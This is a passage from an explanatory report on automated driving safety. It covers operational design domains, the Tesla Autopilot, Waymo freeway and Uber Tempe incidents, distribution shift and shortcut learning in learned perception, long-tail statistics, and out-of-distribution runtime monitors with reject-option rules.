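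Both changes are improvements. A car can have several features, and leaving the ODD of one need not affect the others. "Violation" also suggests that someone broke a rule, but a car that runs into fog may be outside its ODD through nobody's fault. The new phrase describes the car's situation without implying blame.

The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN commission UNECE, covers ODDs as well as performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. These categories don't depend on whether a vehicle is outside its ODD, since a critical situation, such as a child running into the road, can arise well inside it. The text is not yet final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles asked in September for a revised draft to go to the vehicle standards forum, which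 UNECE hosts, in November 2026.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of people using automation outside its intended conditions. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time it is on. Tesla intended its steering feature for highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach, also in Florida. The NTSB attributed this crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's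 inattention, and named Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate as a contributing factor. It also criticised the road safety regulator for having no way to check that carmakers built in such limits.

Tesla told the investigators that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. This argument has some merit, since a Level 2 driver is responsible for watching the road wherever the car is. But a limit that only the driver enforces is just advice, and drivers may be most likely to ignore it after the system has worked well for them on roads outside the ODD. General Motors' Super Cruise, a comparable system, activates only on roads the company has mapped, so a restriction was technically possible.

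In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but did not disable it there. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after cars that had received it crashed.

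Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Those cars come with cruise control that does not steer, and buyers who want automated steering pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla also intends for city streets. Driving on roads with crossing traffic is therefore an intended use of the system, and much of what used to count as misuse no longer does. The question is now whether the software and an attentive driver can cope with a crossing lorry.

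### Waymo and the closed lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix in six events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

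The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. The DMV found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesperson said that the November incidents had followed the restrictions and corrective actions of the spring.

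Waymo responded that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit on Route 101, and suspended freeway rides in its other cities. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description is hard to accept, because the filings and Rivers's figures add up to at least 24 incidents since April, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so an arrangement of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next.

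On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. At the end of the month it still had no permanent fix and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways, though they continued to run on city streets. Waymo was also testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has given no date for lifting its restriction.

#### Was the coned-off lane inside the envelope?

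There is a good case that the roadworks in the May incidents were inside Waymo's operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's statement of its ODD includes freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not mention roadworks, but they are common on freeways, so a commitment to drive on freeways at any hour implies a commitment to handle them. Waymo also treated the May incidents as a software defect.

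The lane was arguably outside the envelope, because the statement covers roads "accessible for ride-hailing" and a lane full of workers and machinery isn't accessible to taxis. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars around certain road features, so it could have excluded known closures without changing the approved domain.

Both are right about different moments. A car approaching the cones is on an open freeway and still inside its envelope, because noticing the closure and staying in an open lane is part of the driving it is there to do. If it fails to do this and passes between the cones, it leaves the envelope, because no taxi should be in the closed section.

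Excluding roadworks from the start would have been of limited help, because a car that must stop or turn off before roadworks still has to recognise them. Waymo gave failure to recognise the construction zone as one of the causes. An exclusion might help more with the other cause, the weight given to other hazards, because a firm rule against crossing a line of cones leaves less to weigh.

Whether the closed lane was inside the ODD makes little difference to who is to blame. If it was inside, Waymo claimed an ability that its cars lacked. If it was outside, the cars should have reached a minimal risk condition, as they were designed to do according to the statement, but they drove on. With Autopilot, calling a road "outside" can shift responsibility towards the driver who chose to switch the system on there, but a Waymo passenger makes no such choice.

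The distinction matters more for the repair. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways. That treats the incidents as failures inside the envelope, to be fixed by improving the cars. Waymo's interim measure instead narrows the envelope. It has to exclude every freeway to be sure of avoiding a few closed lanes, because a map can show where the freeways are but may not show a lane that a road crew coned off an hour ago.

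## Why learned systems do badly on unfamiliar objects and events

Waymo said one possible reason its cars drove into closed freeway lanes was that they failed to recognise construction zones. Engineers usually build this kind of recognition from labelled examples rather than a list of rules. A program adjusts the numbers in a model, typically a neural network with millions or billions of them, until the model's answers match the labels. Models made this way can be excellent in situations that resemble their examples but often do badly in unfamiliar ones.

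### What training guarantees

Say that *x* is a camera image, *y* is the correct answer for it (such as "pedestrian"), and *f* is a model with adjustable numbers θ. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over *n* examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation means training a model to make its average error on a set of examples as small as possible. If the examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, and there are enough of them, the model's average error in use will be close to its average error on examples that the engineers held back from training. This guarantee covers only the average error, and only inputs from the same source as the examples.

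An average can hide rare cases almost completely. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual situations. An automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left about 0.03% of the total. A model that failed on every one of those miles and drove perfectly on the rest would have an average error of about 0.03%. Engineers can give rare cases extra weight only when their data includes examples of them.

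If the training data contain no examples of an object or event, they can't be used to check whether a model handles it well. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3.1 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 12.3 metres from 40 km/h. A straight line through those two points is off by at most 0.8 metres between them, but at 120 km/h it predicts 49 metres when the car needs 111. More measurements between 20 and 40 km/h would eventually rule out the straight line, but a flexible model could still fit them with many different curves that diverge outside that range.

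### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write P(X) for how often each input occurs, P(Y) for how often each answer is the right one, and P(Y|X) for the probability of an answer given the input. Researchers then distinguish three kinds of shift:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Snow covers half of a stop sign, which still means stop.
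- In label shift, P(Y) changes but each kind of thing looks the same as before. A car trained in suburbs with few cyclists moves to a university town full of them, and may be too slow to conclude that a doubtful shape is a cyclist.
- In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but generally not in New York City, so the same view through the windscreen calls for a different action.

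An object of a kind that never appeared in training is an extreme label shift, because its frequency rises from zero.

Shifts don't always make a model worse. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for real-world shifts that reduce performance and found several that did not, including moving a model that recognises objects on the road from one location to another. Whether a shift matters depends on what the model learned to rely on.

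### A new object and an old list

Many recognition systems choose from a fixed list of categories. The network gives each category *k* a raw score *z*ₖ, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The network's output probabilities always add up to 1, so it has to divide all of the probability among the categories it has. Suppose the categories are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and a kangaroo on the road gets raw scores of 1, 3 and 0. The softmax formula then gives "pedestrian" a probability of 84%. Raw scores of −9, −7 and −10 would produce the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. The 84% therefore means that the kangaroo looks more like a pedestrian than like a vehicle or a cyclist, though it may look very little like any of them.

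A wrong label may do no harm if it leads to the right action, such as braking for a kangaroo classified as a pedestrian. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested this in a driving simulator by having animals cross the road instead of pedestrians. Two of the systems were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which stand upright on long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles, which the systems often misclassified or ignored.

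Developers can solve the mathematical problem by adding an "other" category, but they then have to decide how the car should respond to an object classified only as "other".

### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also give the right answers in training for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. The usual name for this problem, shortcut learning, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on standard tests but fails when conditions change. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that when an easy feature is enough to classify the examples correctly, networks tend to learn it rather than the features that make the object what it is.

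In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving systems on pairs of routes with the same road and traffic, but with one deliberate change on the second route. They scored each system from 0 to 100 by combining its driving score with the share of routes it completed successfully. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a construction site with a large warning sign and traffic cones, but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the sign. It receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't have missed the obstruction. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the warning sign, although it has a laser scanner that measures the shape of whatever is ahead.

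Both systems had apparently learned to change lanes for a familiar arrangement of roadworks equipment, but not that a car can't drive through solid objects. The same habit can also cause needless manoeuvres. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because developers usually draw test and training examples from the same source, so both contain the misleading cue. Shortcuts also seem unusually damaging. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared several kinds of shift and found that misleading correlations in the training data were harder for models than any of the others, and harder than some combinations of the others.

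### Why events are harder than objects

A single photograph is usually enough to identify a sofa on the road, but an event unfolds over time, and its meaning often depends on what people intend. In a rolling roadblock, for example, any single image shows only a police car changing lanes. A driver has to watch for longer to see that the car is weaving slowly across the whole road, and must also understand that the officer wants everyone to stay behind.

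Events are also much more numerous than objects. Suppose there are 100 kinds of road user and each can do 10 different things. That makes 1,000 cases to learn, but almost 500,000 possible pairs, and the right response to a pair may differ from the right response to either case alone. For example, a car normally moves over to pass a stopped lorry and slows for a cyclist, but if a cyclist is coming round the lorry from the other side, the car should wait.

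The *Fail2Drive* results fit this account. For the four strongest systems, the average fall in score depended heavily on what the new route changed:

| What changed | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| The look of something to slow down for | An animal crosses in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| The look or layout of something to steer around | An unfamiliar obstacle blocks the lane | 33.6% |
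| The behaviour required | Lorries block every lane, so the car must stop and wait | 53.6% |

In one of the behavioural tests, a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo, a system that can describe in words what it is doing, hit them in 87% of runs. It often slowed down while describing a car or cyclist that wasn't there, apparently because those were the only things it had learned to follow. In situations they hadn't practised, the systems mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping.

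The 53.6% figure somewhat overstates the difficulty of behaviour because it includes a case that is at least partly a visual trick, in which a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, stands across the road. Every system fell from about 100 to 0 in that case. But the systems also did badly when ordinary vans and lorries blocked the road.

A rare object matters mainly if it changes what the car should do. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of unusual driving scenes, includes a scene with a rare object only if the object calls for a real response, such as braking. A broken-down lorry is a better test than a camel in a field beside the motorway, even though the camel is much rarer, because the car may have to brake for the lorry.

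### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did in the last few seconds. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph.

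| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
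| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian while she crossed the road. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed or direction. It then treated her as either stationary or moving along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software might have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

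The car had enough time to stop before hitting the pedestrian, but its software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her.

The system then did nothing for another second. Uber had programmed this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle real emergencies. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment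 and supervision as contributing factors.

The car's software had categories for both pedestrians and bicycles, though people often attribute the crash to an unfamiliar object. The software had trouble with the combination, and with a person crossing where the designers hadn't expected anyone to cross. The surroundings were ordinary. The road was dry and lit, the speed was within Uber's limit for the tests, and Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

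Part of the problem also came from design decisions rather than learning. Uber's designers had set the software to treat anything classified as "other" as stationary, and to discard an object's history when its classification changed. If the software had kept track of a thing moving steadily towards the car's path, it could have braked without identifying it. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. The NTSB also reports that Volvo, which made the car, ran simulations of the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In these simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

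### The long tail in numbers

Each kind of rare event is unlikely on any given day, but there are so many kinds that a car will keep meeting them. Engineers call this the long tail. A simple model shows how quickly experience can reduce the problem.

Suppose there are 10,000 types of rare event, and a car meets each type once per 10 million miles on average. It then meets some rare event about every 1,000 miles. If events occur independently, the chance that a particular type is still unseen after *T* million miles is exp(−*T*/10). After 10 million miles of training, about 3,679 types (37%) remain unseen, and the car meets a new one about every 2,700 miles. After 50 million miles, about 67 types remain unseen, and the car meets a new one about every 148,000 miles.

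That is rapid progress, but a fleet driving a million miles a week would still meet six or seven new types the following week. The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that one encounter is enough to learn from.

The assumption that every type is equally common is more generous still. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the types are fairly common, each occurring once per 1.1 million miles, and the other 9,000 occur only once per 100 million miles each. A car still meets a rare event about every 1,000 miles, but further training now does much less good:

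| Training miles | Equal frequencies: miles between new types | Unequal frequencies: miles between new types |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,700 | 12,300 |
| 50 million | 148,000 | 18,300 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 30,200 |

When some types are more common than others, the fleet does better at first because it quickly learns the common ones. But it meets each of the others so seldom that going from 10 million to 100 million miles makes surprises only about two and a half times rarer. If all types were equally common, the same increase in mileage would make surprises about 8,000 times rarer.

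If type *i* of object or event occurs λᵢ times per mile, a fleet that has driven *T* miles encounters new types at a rate of Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢ*T*) per mile. Each term is largest when λᵢ = 1/*T*, so most of the new types are ones that occur about once in the distance the fleet has already driven. If every tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of types, the fleet encounters as many new types in each doubling of its mileage as in the previous one. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles would then have to drive another 100 million to encounter as many new types as it did in its second million.

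These figures show why a good record over many miles is weaker evidence about unfamiliar events than about familiar ones. They can't predict any actual fleet's performance, because nobody knows the real number of types or their frequencies.

### Older tests of unfamiliar images

Researchers began to measure these weaknesses systematically in the late 2010s, mostly with photographs. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. The 50,000 images included chairs lying on their sides and teapots seen from above. Leading recognition models did 40–45% worse on them than on other benchmarks. Since the objects were ordinary, the models had evidently depended on seeing them in their usual positions and places.

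In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by adding 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They applied each kind at five strengths. Between AlexNet, an early network, and the later ResNet-50, errors on clean images fell by 45%, but errors on the damaged images, averaged over the kinds of damage, fell by only 23%.

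Both tests used artificial changes, but Koh and colleagues collected ten datasets with shifts that occur naturally. A model that detected tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new one. A model that flagged abusive online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but 56.0% of the time on comments about the demographic group it handled worst. Training methods meant to cope with shifts mostly didn't help, and one of them lowered the tumour model's accuracy at the new hospital to 59.5%. Koh and colleagues chose datasets where performance dropped, so their results show how much a shift can reduce accuracy but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

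### The case that broad training has solved the problem

The models in those tests had learned from curated collections with fixed lists of categories. Many newer models learn first from hundreds of millions or billions of images and captions from the web, a stage called pretraining. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can describe an object using any words in their vocabulary, so they don't have to label a kangaroo as a pedestrian.

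In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, pretraining raised the accuracy of one widely used network under distribution shift from 60% to 83% on controlled datasets and from 53% to 68% on real-world ones.

Pretrained models may do well on tests like ImageNet-C only because the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures, so the test images are no longer unfamiliar. To address this, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, created six distortions that are very rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other photographs or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models, but in this study the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

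The long-tail calculation also supports broad training. The number of event types depends on how well the driver generalises. A driver who understands that large solid objects in the lane are dangerous can treat a fallen sofa, mattress and fridge as the same type. Suppose pretraining lets a model merge the 10,000 equally common types into 1,000 groups of ten. The car then meets each group once per million miles on average, and after 10 million miles the chance that any group remains unseen is less than 5%.

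This is a strong case, and it makes out of date the familiar criticism that a learned system has to fit every new object into a short list of known categories. But *LAION-C* tests only covariate shift. The pictures looked strange but showed familiar things, which the models had to sort into 16 categories such as dogs, boats and chairs. Driving also requires a model to notice when a familiar thing isn't as it should be, and to respond.

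Pretraining can make it harder for a model to notice what is unusual about a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), leading models of the time correctly answered every question about ordinary pictures of well-known things. When researchers altered the pictures, for example by giving an animal an extra leg, and asked the models to count, accuracy averaged 17%. The models tended to give the answer that would have been right for the normal animal. Getting some models to point at each part before counting raised their accuracy on the animals to between 83% and 90%, so they could use the information in the image. Newer models may do better, but a driver who expects a road to look normal is prone to the same kind of mistake.

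### From recognising to reacting

Recent tests of driving models suggest that their main weakness has moved from recognising things to responding to them. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited real driving scenes to put a pedestrian or a stationary car where the test car was about to go. They changed only the pixels showing the object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the two versions had to come from the added object. An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

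Six driving models built on large pretrained networks were tested with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. Four of them produced safe plans only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points more often than if they had ignored the pedestrian. The other two, both from Nvidia, did considerably better, but even in the best result 62% of plans were unsafe. The cars were travelling at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed, a pedestrian two seconds ahead is 22 metres away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in less than 8 metres. The Nvidia models' written reasoning often mentioned the pedestrian, but the models then failed to brake enough.

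Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found the same gap in a thousand real scenes with conditions such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. Most models that reason in words before acting planned better than models that don't, which supports the case for broad training. But the actions a model described disagreed with the actions it planned in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. For example, a model might write that it would slow down for a closed lane and then plan to continue at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the written action was usually better, and carrying it out instead of the plan typically improved the driving.

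The likely explanation is that these models learned to recognise things from the whole web but learned to drive from a much narrower set of recordings. Wagner and colleagues report that about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a well-known driving dataset, are going straight or making a regular turn. Emergency stops are scarce in such data because good drivers seldom need them. Training a general model on driving may also erase some of what it learned before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 rare scenes to measure that loss.

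Scores on Waymo's collection of rare scenes look better but are hard to interpret. Experts rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, with safe and feasible paths rated at least 6, and a model scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated path. The best of the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail averaged 7.99. That average doesn't show how many plans scored below 6, and no plan can score below 4, however bad it is. Waymo also found the scenes by searching for situations that somebody had thought to describe, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control, so the collection contains relatively few situations that nobody had anticipated.

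These tests all used research models on recorded or simulated roads. A company that runs driverless taxis can add separate emergency braking and far more training data, and its crash record is better evidence of how its cars perform. The tests do show that part of the old criticism still holds, because a learned driving system can identify everything in a scene and still do the wrong thing if its driving examples included too few cases of the right response.

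This weakness is easier to repair than a failure of perception. Theodoridis and colleagues gave one of their six models brief extra training on edited scenes, changing only the part that produces the driving plan. It learned to brake hard, including for objects it hadn't trained on and in completely real scenes, and its ordinary driving barely got worse. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that artificially generated scenes of rare events made a driving model more robust in simulation. Progress on less specific problems has been slower. *Fail2Drive* tests systems on unfamiliar routes and forbids training on the test scenarios. On those routes, *BLUE* (2026) raised the success rate of a comparable system from 55% to 59%.

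Extra training works best when engineers know what to train for. Theodoridis and colleagues knew that their model needed to brake for things in its path, and they could produce as many examples as they liked. Engineers can't generate examples of a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the car will respond to it with whatever behavior it has already learned.

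## Whether a system can tell that it is outside

A car that can't handle a hazard may still slow down, stop or call for help, as long as its software detects that something is wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for trouble during operation. Some monitors compare measurements with the written limits of the envelope. Others estimate how much the current input differs from a model's training data.

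### Checking the listed conditions

An attribute monitor can be a few lines of code. The hypothetical harbour ferry has a wind limit of 12 m/s, so its monitor reads the wind gauge and raises an alarm above that speed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify simple rules of this kind.

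Choosing the number in the rule takes more care. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, warn that sensor readings arrive late, contain noise and drift as the sensor ages. Suppose a squall can raise the wind by 1 m/s per minute, and the ferry's readings lag two minutes behind the wind. The wind may have reached 12 m/s when the monitor reads 10, so the alarm has to go off at 10. A wind that hovers around 10 m/s would then switch the alarm on and off repeatedly, so the designers might clear it only after several minutes below 9. Each precaution keeps the ferry in port on some days when it could have sailed.

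Sometimes no sensor measures the attribute directly. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car has a limit on rainfall but no rain gauge, so it uses the sensor that controls its automatic wipers. This works because the wipers switch to their fastest setting when rainfall is still below the limit. Other attributes need a detector, which can fail. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* considers this problem for automated trucks, and its 2025 case study suggests tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall.

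A monitor also has to switch to tighter limits when a part fails. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues give the example of a car with partly failed brakes, which might continue safely at a lower speed. A monitor that still used the original limits would report no problem even if the car was going too fast for its weakened brakes.

An attribute monitor can't detect a condition that nobody listed or that no sensor measures. Dario and colleagues had this problem when they tested monitors for software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Their ODD required clear daylight and no fog, but the image collection held no weather records, so their attribute monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. The monitor's readings didn't change when they added artificial fog to the images.

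### Scoring unfamiliarity

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call an out-of-distribution detector, doesn't need a list of conditions. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Four signals are common:

- Confidence: the highest probability that the model gives to any category. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Distance: how far the model's internal description of the input lies from its descriptions of training examples.
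- Disagreement: how much several separately trained models differ in their answers.
- Reconstruction error: how badly a network that has learned to compress and rebuild familiar images rebuilds this one.

A widely used distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, takes four steps to set up and use:

1. Engineers run the training images through the finished network and record each image's features, the numbers that the network computes just before its answer.
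2. They calculate the average features μ꜀ of each category *c*, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features *z*, the monitor computes (*z* − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ꜀) for every category and keeps the smallest result.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if that result exceeds a threshold, which engineers set so that, say, 95% of familiar images pass.

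Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but this example uses two. Pedestrians average (2, 6) and vehicles average (9, 1). The features are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. A kangaroo at (5, 6) has a squared distance of 3²/1 + 0²/4 = 9 from the pedestrians and 4²/1 + 5²/4 = 22.25 from the vehicles, so its score is the smaller distance, 9. A person in an odd costume at (2, 9) scores 0²/1 + 3²/4 = 2.25. Both are three units from the average pedestrian, but the costumed person differs in the feature that varies more. If the features follow a bell curve, a threshold of 5.99 passes about 95% of familiar images, so only the kangaroo sets off the alarm.

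This depends on the network having features that separate kangaroos from people. If it never needed such features to tell pedestrians from vehicles, it might place the kangaroo at (2, 6), where it would pass as a typical pedestrian. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced this failure with a network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a score marking it as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

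Li and colleagues argue that the other signals also measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that no single category clearly stands out in the model's output, which often happens with familiar images that contain several objects. The model may still classify an unfamiliar object with high confidence. They tested 14 image models with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average the confidence-type scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between models shrinks with more training data because the models converge, but the number of unfamiliar objects in the world stays the same. The training error of a modern image generator, which is closely related to reconstruction error, also failed.

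An "other" category has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with broader training do better, but even with their largest model, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't separate some of the unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

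### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise some needless alarms and miss some errors. A car may brake correctly for the first zebra it meets, while Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, which are a common sight. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers with a simulated detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector usually still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones.

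A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs can reject ones the system would have classified correctly. At one level of added brightness, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. If a monitor rejected all of those images as unfamiliar, four out of five rejections would be unnecessary.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how well it predicts the model's errors. Some researchers now train monitors to predict these errors directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that estimates whether an object detector has missed a person. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether an image has activated the internal features that a landing model relies on, because the model can give a confident answer for a normal-looking image that has not activated them.

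A monitor may not need to read a driving model's internal state to predict when the model will plan a path far from the correct one. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026), a monitor that read the internal state reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

### When to decline

A monitor's score has to lead to a decision about whether to use the model's answer. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write the expected cost of answering for an input *x* as

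*r*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) × ℓ(*y*, *h*(*x*))

where *h*(*x*) is the classifier's answer, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right one, and ℓ is the cost of giving the first when the second is true. If declining costs ε, the classifier should answer when *r*(*x*) is below ε and decline when it is above. If every error costs the same, the rule becomes simpler, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows: answer only if the probability of being right exceeds

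1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a car is 95% sure that the lane ahead is clear, and that driving into an obstruction would be 50 times as bad as a needless stop on a quiet street. The car should drive on only if it is more than 1 − 1/50 = 98% sure, so it should stop. In the fast lane of a motorway, a stop might be 20 times as bad as on the quiet street. The threshold then falls to 1 − 20/50 = 60%, so a car that is 95% sure should drive on.

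Chow's rule needs true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. This can happen with unfamiliar inputs, such as the kangaroo that a classifier with a fixed list of categories labeled a pedestrian with 84% confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where an input could belong to either of two known categories, from novelty rejection, where the training data included little or nothing like it. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well, but the model may have no usable probability estimate for a novel input.

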